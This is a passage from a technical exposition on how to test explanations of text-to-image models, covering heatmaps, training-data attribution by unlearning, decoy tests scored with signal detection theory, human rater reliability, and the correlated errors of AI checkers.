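After ten pictures, American-looking houses could still be in the minority. After 100, they are almost certainly in the majority, but their share is uncertain by about nine points either way. Comparing prompts takes even more pictures. If one wording gives 70 American-looking houses out of 100 and another gives 60, the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 23 points.

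Claiming that a model never draws something is also risky. If none of ten pictures shows a thatched roof, the model could still draw one up to 26% of the time. After 100 pictures without one, that upper limit falls to 3%.

These intervals account only for chance differences between seeds. They apply to one prompt with one group of settings, and are valid only if people can recognise an American-looking house consistently. They also do not show what causes a tendency, which could be the training photographs, their captions or the way the model handles a short prompt.

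Software can help people find patterns in large collections of pictures that they could not find by looking at one picture. *ASAP* (Huang, Ueno and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts real and generated pictures by the features a fake-image detector uses. The tool groups similar pictures into cells and marks the cells where the detector was often wrong. In the paper's worked example, the detector missed many fakes in one cell of horse heads but few in a neighbouring cell. The difference came mainly from one of the detector's 16 features, whose heatmaps highlighted the area near the horses' eyes.

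However, those heatmaps explain the detector, not the generator that drew the horses. A cell that an analyst notices isn't a random sample, so the analyst should count the pattern again in newly generated pictures before claiming it is common. In one study, all ten users could describe patterns in the collections. They tended to find the same obvious patterns but differed on the finer ones.

Large collections don't eliminate rival explanations either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a highlighted mouth shows where the detector found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was the mouth's shape, texture or edges.

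### Words with no place in the picture

A phrase like "oil painting" affects the whole picture, so there is no correct region for its heatmap to cover. As with the map for a comma, an evenly bright map may reflect only faint attention that the software has scaled up.

A different measurement avoids the need for a location. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, have the network predict the noise twice from the same noisy grid, once with the full prompt y and once with a prompt y₋ that leaves out one concept. The difference,

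ε̂(zₜ, t, y) − ε̂(zₜ, t, y₋),

is the concept's contribution at that step. In their example, y is "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and y₋ is "pencil drawing". They use the difference to trace training images, but its size could also show whether a style phrase was affecting the prediction at all. It wouldn't show that the phrase made the picture look more like an oil painting. For that, someone has to compare finished pictures with and without the phrase, over several seeds.

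When a model leaves out something the prompt asked for, the image can't show why. Suppose a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra produces only a giraffe. The vector for "zebra" may have had little effect, the word may have affected the giraffe instead, or a zebra may have begun to form and then disappeared. The finished image is consistent with all three explanations.

Removing "and a zebra" from the prompt and generating the image again from the same seed narrows the possibilities. If the two pictures are identical, the phrase had no visible effect. If the giraffe has faint stripes in the first picture but not the second, the phrase was acting on the wrong animal. To find out whether a zebra formed and disappeared, the tester has to look at the intermediate steps, which are hard to read.

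### While the picture is still noise

During generation, the grid is approximately a mixture of a clean picture z₀ and noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

During generation, ᾱₜ rises from near zero towards one. When it is 0.01, the clean picture has a weight of 0.1 and the noise a weight of 0.995, so a person sees only static. These early steps can still decide what the picture contains, as they did with the cats that Mazur and colleagues removed in FLUX.

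A tool can instead display the model's current estimate of the clean picture,

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

The model's estimate of the clean picture is easier to look at than the noisy image, but it can mislead. It is roughly an average of the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise. If half of them have a red apple and half have a green one, the average may have a brownish apple, although the model would never finish with that colour. A viewer might think that the apple started brown and later turned red.

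Finished pictures are a better guide to when the colour became fixed. The tester starts with "a red apple", switches the prompt to "a green apple" after 5, 10 or 15 of the 30 steps, and lets each generation finish. If the apple is still red after a switch at step 15 but not after one at step 10, the prompt stopped affecting the colour between those steps.

Measurements inside the network can also detect differences that nobody could see. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a diffusion model the same noisy grid with each of two prompts that differ in one respect, such as colour, and record how the activations differ. They track this difference across the denoising steps and look for training images that produce a similar pattern.

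In an experiment with coloured shapes, the measurements best separated matching training images from the rest late in the process, when little noise remained, but the model may have settled the shape or colour at a different point.

### Does a similar training photograph matter?

A likeness to a training photograph suggests influence but doesn't prove it. Testing for influence requires retraining the model without the photograph. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, ran this test with groups of images on diffusion models trained on COCO, whose 118,287 images are few enough to make repeated training practical. For each of 110 generated pictures, they used several methods to pick the training images that seemed most influential. They removed those images, trained a new model, and measured how much worse it was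 at predicting the noise added to the generated picture. They also generated a new picture from the same starting noise and prompt to compare with the original, since separately trained diffusion models tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise.

The table shows the increase in prediction error, in thousandths.

| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
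| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Most similar pixels | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Most similar captions (CLIP) | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Most similar image features (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| D-TRAK, an estimate from gradients | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning, the researchers' method | 5.6 | 9.8 |

The random row shows how much the error rises just from training a new model on slightly less data. Removing the 500 images with the most similar pixels raised the error only slightly more than that. Removing the 500 closest matches according to DINO, a network that summarises what an image contains, raised it by 1.3 more than random removal did, compared with 2.1 more for the best method. Programs chose all of these images, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would do by eye.

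The unlearning method reverses the obvious procedure. Instead of making the model forget each training image in turn and checking the generated picture, it makes the model forget the generated picture and checks which training images suffer. A penalty discourages changes that would damage the rest of the model's knowledge. The score for a training image x is

τ(x) = L(x, θ′) − L(x, θ),

where L is the model's error on x, θ is the original model and θ′ is the model after forgetting. The method needs only one round of forgetting per generated picture, but it still has to recalculate the error for every training image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a search system to imitate these slow scores, which cut the time to a few seconds. Such a search still finds images by similarity, but it has learned from estimates of influence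 which similarities matter.

When a model is too large to retrain, researchers can create a test case in which they know that certain images influenced the model. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, tuned a finished model on one or a few chosen images, generated new pictures with it, and checked how highly each attribution method ranked the chosen images among other training images. But a few images added after the main training may leave clearer traces than the same images would among millions of others.

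Even retraining can give a misleading answer if it removes one image at a time. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 nearly identical photographs of red apples. Removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all of them changes the generated apple completely. The photographs would then matter as a group, even though no single one was necessary. The 2024 unlearning method scores images individually, and its developers acknowledge that it can miss such interactions.

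### Different sources for different parts

The apple's shape may also come from some photographs and its colour from others. Park and colleagues tested this by training a small diffusion model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then having it draw a red triangle, which was not in the training data. The shape must have come from the blue triangles and the colour from the red circles, so no single training image resembles the picture in both shape and colour.

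Two earlier methods, DAS and D-TRAK, rank training images by their influence on the whole picture. All of their top ten images had the right shape, but none had the right colour. Concept-TRAK, which targets a particular concept, scored 80% for shape and 90% for colour. When the model instead drew combinations it had seen in training, all three methods scored 100%, because images that resembled the whole picture also had the right shape and colour.

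Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with coloured shapes and got the opposite result for D-TRAK, which found the colour almost perfectly but nearly always missed the shape. How a method fails evidently depends on details of the model and the test. Zhang and colleagues' own method scored 92% for shape and 94% for colour among the top ten images.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look because they count whether the retrieved images contain the requested shape or colour. A program that searched the training data for red things would score 100% on colour without using the generator, much like the object detector that draws a convincing heatmap from the finished picture. Concept-TRAK was also given the concept to look for, while the earlier methods weren't. Park and colleagues say that methods designed for whole images naturally struggle on this test.

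Park and colleagues also ran a test with known sources, which is harder to pass by accident. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 a new concept from example images, storing it in a special token and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then tested whether their method could find those examples among 100,000 other images. On 48 test pictures, the full method's top-ten recall was 0.955, compared with 0.04 for TRAK, the method it extends.

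Zhang and colleagues also retrained a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 adapted to paintings in two styles. Removing all the ukiyo-e prints (a Japanese style) from the training images increased the model's error more on ukiyo-e pictures than on post-impressionist ones, even after they corrected for the effect of removing the same number of random images. Removing the post-impressionist paintings had the reverse effect. This confirms that a style depends on its training images, but it doesn't test the method's rankings.

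In a further experiment, the researchers removed the training images that their method ranked highest and retrained the models. The models changed more than they did after random removal, which supports the rankings to some extent. But the researchers measured changes in the model as a whole. To show that particular images gave a picture its style, they would have to remove those images, retrain the model and generate the picture again.

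Attribution can also focus on part of a generated image. For an image with a motorcycle and a stop sign, the 2024 unlearning method made the model forget only the area around one object at a time, and found different training images for each. *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also locates the influential regions inside the training images. A viewer could then compare a generated apple with a photographed one instead of comparing two whole kitchens. Seeing the likeness more clearly would not show that the photographed apple had any influence, which would still require a test by removal.

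### When the generator is closed

Users of a closed commercial generator can't run most of these tests, because they can't swap vectors, switch prompts partway through or remove training images. *Nonparametric Data Attribution* (2025) offers a method for such cases that compares patches of the generated picture with patches of training images, without using the model. But the method requires the training images, which outsiders usually don't have either.

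Huang, Weng and Yang (2025), in *PXGen*, note that companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give outsiders access to the training of their models. In their method, a tester chooses pictures, passes them through a model and measures how well the model reproduces them. The method needs a model that accepts and encodes pictures, and they demonstrated it only on small models.

One model trained only on handwritten zeros still reproduced some pictures of the digit 1 accurately. A closed generator's ability to redraw a photograph closely therefore does not prove that it was trained on that photograph, or even on others of the same kind.

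Closed systems may instead provide text, such as a rewritten prompt, a composition plan like the one Canva's Craft writes, or written reasoning. If users can read this text, it may seem to explain the picture, but what is needed to check it depends on the claims in it.

When a company shows a user a rewritten prompt, it is claiming that the image model received that prompt. If the prompt mentions a green apple and the picture shows a red one, either the model received different text or it failed to follow the prompt. The picture can't show which, but the company's records could. Even if the apple is green, those records are the only direct evidence that the model received the prompt as shown.

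A plan that puts the apple left of centre could match the picture even if the image model didn't use the plan, because the model might usually put apples there. If the system lets users edit the plan, they can move the apple to the right and count how often it appears there in the new pictures. If users can't edit the plan, only the company can run that test.

A written reason is harder to check. Suppose that the system states that it made the apple red to give the scene a warm mood. A language model could write that sentence about any red apple, whether or not mood had anything to do with the colour. If the stated reason is right, asking for a cold mood should make red apples less common. For a user who can't fix the seed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pictures needed for each wording is about

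(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90.

Even then, getting fewer red apples would show only that the requested mood can affect the colour. The first apple might have been red for another reason, such as the word "red" in the prompt. The company could regenerate that picture from its original seed, changing only the mood, but a user can't.

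## How can a check be built that a wrong explanation would fail?

Changing something and regenerating the picture tests an explanation only if the tester has decided in advance which results would count against it. Testing whether people can spot wrong explanations also requires showing them some wrong ones.

### From an impression to a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticised research on neural networks for relying too heavily on intuitions from individual examples, including saliency maps. They wanted researchers to use these intuitions to form hypotheses that could turn out false. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim useful for debugging needs a stable part of the model to act on, a predictable effect of doing so, and clear criteria for success or failure.

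The claim that "apple" acted where its map is bright doesn't yet meet these conditions, but a version for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could. The tester marks the brightest tenth of the map for "apple" and a non-overlapping area of the same size from the map for "table". Using the same seed, the tester makes one picture with the word "apple" suppressed in the first area and another with it suppressed in the second. A viewer who doesn't know which picture is which picks the one where the fruit has changed more. The tester does this with 16 seeds, and the map passes if the viewer picks the picture changed in the "apple" area at least 12 times.

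If the choice of area made no difference, a map would still pass about 4% of the time. A map that marks the more important area for 80% of seeds would fail about one time in five, so a single failure isn't conclusive. The tester should write down the pass mark of 12 out of 16 before generating any images, because otherwise someone who already believes the map may see ten as good support.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) adds that researchers should ask whether another plausible mechanism predicts the same result. Here, suppressing any word inside the fruit might disturb it, so the tester should also suppress "wooden" in the bright area. If the fruit changes just as much, the result shows that the area is sensitive to suppression, not that "apple" acted there.

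The paper also recommends trying a method on systems whose design is already known. A tester could block "apple" from acting on the left half of the grid throughout generation. An ordinary attention map would then have to be blank on the left, but a map from another method might be bright there. That map would be wrong about where the word acted directly, even if it matched the picture well.

### Helping users say something testable

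Users rarely phrase their impressions this precisely. In *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, Nuthalapati and colleagues describe three gaps between a chart and the conclusion someone draws from it. People may misread the chart, for example by looking on the axis for a value that the colour encodes. The chart may also be the wrong type for the question, or the conclusion may be too vague to test.

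In the Reverse Mapping tool, the user types an observation in ordinary words. GPT-4o turns it into a statement about a value, a correlation or a comparison, and the user picks any missing details from a menu. The tool then highlights the relevant parts of the chart. If another type of chart would suit the statement better, the tool draws that chart too.

In one example, the charts explain a model that predicts how patients' diabetes will progress. A user looks at a scatter plot and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression in most patients. The tool rewrites this as a claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side, and the new chart shows that the claim is false.

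Nuthalapati and colleagues tested the tool online with 25 people, and 84% called the added visuals very helpful. When participants had written something wrong and hadn't noticed from the original chart, they spotted the mistake 56% of the time after seeing the new one. This comes closer to measuring error detection than most of the studies of image generators. But the researchers don't say how many such mistakes there were, and they had no comparison group that looked at the old chart again, which might have been enough to catch some of the mistakes.

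The mistakes were also people's misreadings of charts, not faults in the explanations. All the charts came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features, which here were the columns of a patient table. Nobody tested whether the SHAP values described the model correctly, and nobody has tried the tool on images.

The same approach could still help users of image generators. Suppose a user writes that "red" leaked onto the table. A tool could prompt the user to specify at which step and how much. The attention map can show whether a claim such as "At step 20, more than half of the attention for 'red' falls outside the apple" is false. If the claim holds, the user can then predict what will happen to the table when "red" is suppressed there.

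### Choosing the decoys

The easiest way to make decoys for a heatmap test is to swap maps.

| Decoy shown as the map for "apple" | How a viewer could reject it |
|---|---|
| The map for "table" from the same picture | It marks the wrong object. |
| The map for "apple" from another seed | It marks a place where this picture has no apple. |
| A neat outline of the fruit, in a picture where "apple" acted on the table | It looks right, so the viewer has to compare pictures with the word suppressed in different places. |

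Some swaps produce a map that is right by accident, for example when the apple is in the same place for both seeds. The tester therefore needs to determine which maps are right without relying on how they look, and can do this by running the suppression test on every map, including the decoys.

The real maps need to vary too. If they all fit the objects neatly and all the decoys look odd, people can get a perfect score by judging neatness, and the check would again measure how plausible the maps are. The set should include some implausible real maps and some plausible decoys.

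In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether AI models can grade scientific drawings, such as circuits and geometric constructions. They made wrong examples by altering either the drawing or the task it was supposed to answer. For a heatmap, the equivalent is to replace either the map or the word above it. The researchers also discarded altered drawings that were badly blurred or had illegible text, so that poor quality wouldn't give the errors away. A decoy heatmap should likewise have the same smoothness and colour scale as a real one.

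Statisticians have a related method for charts, the lineup protocol. As *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains, the viewer sees one chart of the real data among several made from simulated data in which the supposed pattern is absent. If the real data lack the pattern too, a viewer picks the real chart out of m charts with probability 1/m. With the usual 19 simulated charts, m is 20 and the probability is 5%.

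To check a heatmap, ten people could each try to pick the map for "apple" out of a lineup of five. If they guessed independently, five or more would be right only about 3% of the time. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) adjusts this calculation because charts in the same lineup aren't independent. A lineup has a known rate of lucky guesses, but because it forces people to pick one map, it can't reveal whether someone would have accepted all five.

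### Scoring acceptances and rejections

Suppose a person sees 100 true maps and 100 decoys, one at a time, and accepts or rejects each. The numbers are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True maps | 90 | 10 |
| Decoys | 60 | 40 |

The person is right about 130 of the 200 maps, or 65%. A study without decoys would have reported only that people accepted 90% of the maps, which sounds like a success.

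Accuracy mixes up two things, how well someone can tell true maps from false ones and how readily they accept maps in general. Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that each map gives the viewer some impression of fit, which varies from map to map along a bell curve. True maps make a better impression on average, and the viewer accepts any map above some personal threshold. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, the sensitivity d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. If H is the share of true maps accepted and F the share of decoys accepted,

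d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.90) − z(0.60) ≈ 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03,

where z(H) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share H of the curve below it. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell the maps apart at all. The readiness to accept is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 ≈ −0.77,

and a negative value means a lean towards accepting. Someone with the same d′ but no lean would accept about 70% of the true maps and 30% of the decoys, and would be right 70% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that oversee other AI systems, points out that the two cases call for different remedies. A warning that some maps are false could make people more suspicious, and so more accurate, without helping them to see any better.

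With few maps, the formula for d′ can give an infinite value. If a person accepts all ten true maps and six of ten decoys, the share of true maps accepted is 1, and z(1) is infinite. One solution is to replace each share with (count + 0.5)/(N + 1), as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. Here that gives shares of 0.95 and 0.59, and a d′ of about 1.46.

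A user mostly wants to know how far to trust a map they have accepted. That also depends on the share b of all maps that are true:

P(true | accepted) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.6(1 − b)).

| Share of all maps that are true | Chance that an accepted map is true |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the person's judgement adds only six points to the score anyone could get without looking, so the 86% mostly reflects the quality of the tool. A study that uses half true maps and half decoys should therefore report H and F separately, so readers can work out the result for a tool with a different share of true maps.

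### How many answers, and whose?

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 65% from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 85

independent answers. Answers from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives 17 answers and the correlation between them is 0.05, the study needs 1 + 16 × 0.05 = 1.8 times as many, or 153 answers from nine people. The pictures matter as well. If everyone judges the same four maps, the result may say little about other maps.

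Researchers who ask people to judge generated images have often left out details about the ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image models and found that only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those 20, four gave the number of ratings per image and none reported how much the raters agreed.

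Raters agreed more when the questions and labels were specific. Otani and colleagues first asked crowd workers to rate images with vague labels such as "good" and "matches somehow". They then used more specific labels, such as "has several minor discrepancies", and asked whether the image looked like a real photo instead of asking about its quality. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its text and from 0.18 to 0.39 for quality or realism, though it was still low. In a test of explanations, "Is the fruit still red?" should likewise produce more agreement than "Is this explanation good?"

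The results also depended on how workers were recruited and how many ratings each image received. Workers chosen only for age and past approval rates gave Stable Diffusion's pictures an average of 3.81 out of 5 for realism and barely agreed with one another. When workers also had to be in an English-speaking country, the average fell to 2.83 and agreement rose. With only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion's pictures sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did, but this result disappeared with more ratings.

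The number of prompts needed for a stable ranking is less clear. Otani and colleagues, who compared four models, give it as more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another. None of their raters judged an explanation, so these numbers don't directly apply to tests of explanations. But a report on a decoy test should at least give the exact question, how the tester made the decoys, the number of maps and of answers per map, how the tester recruited and paid the raters, and how much the raters agreed.

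### Can a model do part of the checking?

A careful test needs many judgements, and AI models that accept images could supply them cheaply. Chen and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to grade scientific drawings. Given a task and a drawing, it decides whether the drawing is correct, explains why, and suggests a correction if it is wrong. They tested it on 1,350 examples. Another AI model drafted the answers, and two subject experts had to approve each one.

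The model gave the approved verdict in 86.28% of cases, averaged over three kinds of task. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the other models, reached 86.03%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 75.71%. The small model did best on drawings that depend on factual knowledge (94%) and worst on checking whether a drawing followed instructions (76%), the task closest to checking a picture against a prompt. It gave the right verdict, a valid explanation and a workable correction for only 57% of the wrong drawings.

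Two other language models graded those explanations and corrections. Their agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 and 0.76, close to the 0.83 among the experts. These figures describe the graders, not the model that marks the drawings, and they come only from cases where all three experts agreed.

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, used three models to check which cultural values image generators express when the prompt doesn't specify them, as in "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". The models proposed visual evidence, such as a teacher leaning towards a pupil who is speaking, which might suggest that the two have fairly equal standing. The same models then checked whether each piece of evidence was in the picture and whether it supported the value. A value counted as present if at least two of the three models found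 support for it.

The instructions require each model to describe the picture before it assesses the claims. This is sensible, since a claim that a teacher is leaning forward may make a model more likely to see one. But the claims are in the same message as the picture, so the model already has them when it writes the description. A stricter check would request the description separately, without the claims.

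The study also shows a drawback of choosing the evidence before seeing the image. In one version, the models proposed evidence from the written scenario alone, and in the other they were given the image first. Five people reviewed the evidence from each version for 20 images, and the researchers compared the results for 240 combinations of image and value.

| When the models proposed evidence | Both found the value | Only people did | Only models did | Neither did | Agreement |
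|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the picture | 19 | 54 | 0 | 167 | 77.5% |
| After seeing the picture | 52 | 45 | 2 | 141 | 80.4% |

The models in the bottom row agreed with people's answers from the other review 82.9% of the time. These percentages look better than they are, because models that never found any value would still have agreed with people 60% of the time in the bottom row. The models missed nearly half of the values that people found, but almost never found one that people didn't. When what counted as evidence was fixed in advance, they missed about three quarters, because nobody had thought of the form the evidence would take. Someone testing an explanation can reduce this problem by looking freely at one batch of pictures, writing down a prediction, and testing it on a new batch.

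For single pieces of evidence proposed after looking, models and people agreed only 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12. People accepted 216 of the 234 pieces, while the models accepted 142. The models may have been too strict, or the people too lenient, like the person who accepted 60% of the decoys. Lyu and colleagues didn't plant any false evidence, so the figures can't show which.

### Claims about the picture and claims about the generator

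Both systems check claims about what a picture shows, such as whether a circuit drawing connects two resistors in parallel. A model can often determine this from the picture. Neither system receives the generator's activations or a second picture made after an intervention. If someone claimed that the generator drew the circuit in series because it had ignored the word "parallel", the checker could confirm that the circuit is in series but could only guess at the reason.

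Lyu and colleagues asked the generator HiDream-O1 for a picture of a person following through on a choice between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. The checkers could see that the finished picture expressed individualism. But HiDream has a separate component that rewrites prompts, and it had changed this one to a person standing on a mountain summit, with no mention of the family. When the researchers generated the picture again from the same seed without the rewriting, it expressed collectivism. They needed this second picture to trace the difference to the rewriting, because nothing in the first one showed that the prompt had been rewritten.

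Models can still do much of the work of testing an explanation if someone else runs the intervention. In the apple example, a model could look at hundreds of pictures in random order and report the colour of the fruit in each, without knowing which prompts contained "red". It would then have the same role as the annotators in the FLUX experiments by Mazur and colleagues. A person should also judge a random sample of the pictures to measure how often the model is wrong.

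### Mistakes that checkers share

It's tempting to use several models and trust the majority. If three checkers are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the models never disagree to warn anyone.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automatic judge made nearly the same confident errors on text. Shared training is one possible cause, but the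 data couldn't separate it from others, such as judges reading the instructions too literally.

A checker can also share parts or training with the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.x processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and researchers often score its pictures with CLIP. In tests by Otani and colleagues, CLIP gave Stable Diffusion's pictures a slightly higher score for matching their captions than it gave real photographs, although people rated the photographs higher. CLIP gave its highest score to Lafite, an older generator whose training had rewarded it for scoring well with CLIP. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) describes a prompt for two knights fighting on horseback that produced only one knight. People marked the picture down, but CLIP's score didn't reflect the missing knight.

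Newer checkers also have flaws. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports that models sometimes describe an error in an image correctly and then fail to lower its score. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to favour image captions they wrote themselves, and that some favour captions from related models. The study looked at captions, but the same bias could affect the labels of internal features, which a language model often writes. A checker from the same family as the model that wrote a label might accept it partly because of its phrasing.

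Shared training could also hide a real effect. Suppose the generator and the checker have both learned that apples are nearly always red. Removing "red" from the prompt might turn the apple a brownish orange, but the checker might still label it red. The tester would wrongly conclude that the word had no effect, and a second checker with similar training might well make the same error.

Combining models from different developers may help, and a simple ensemble did reduce the bias that Koyama and colleagues measured. But in the study of cultural values, one of the three models agreed with people 85.0% of the time on its own, while the majority vote agreed 80.4% of the time. Decoys help here too, because they show how often each model accepts something false. People should also check some of the answers on which all the models agree, because a mistake they share would otherwise go unnoticed.
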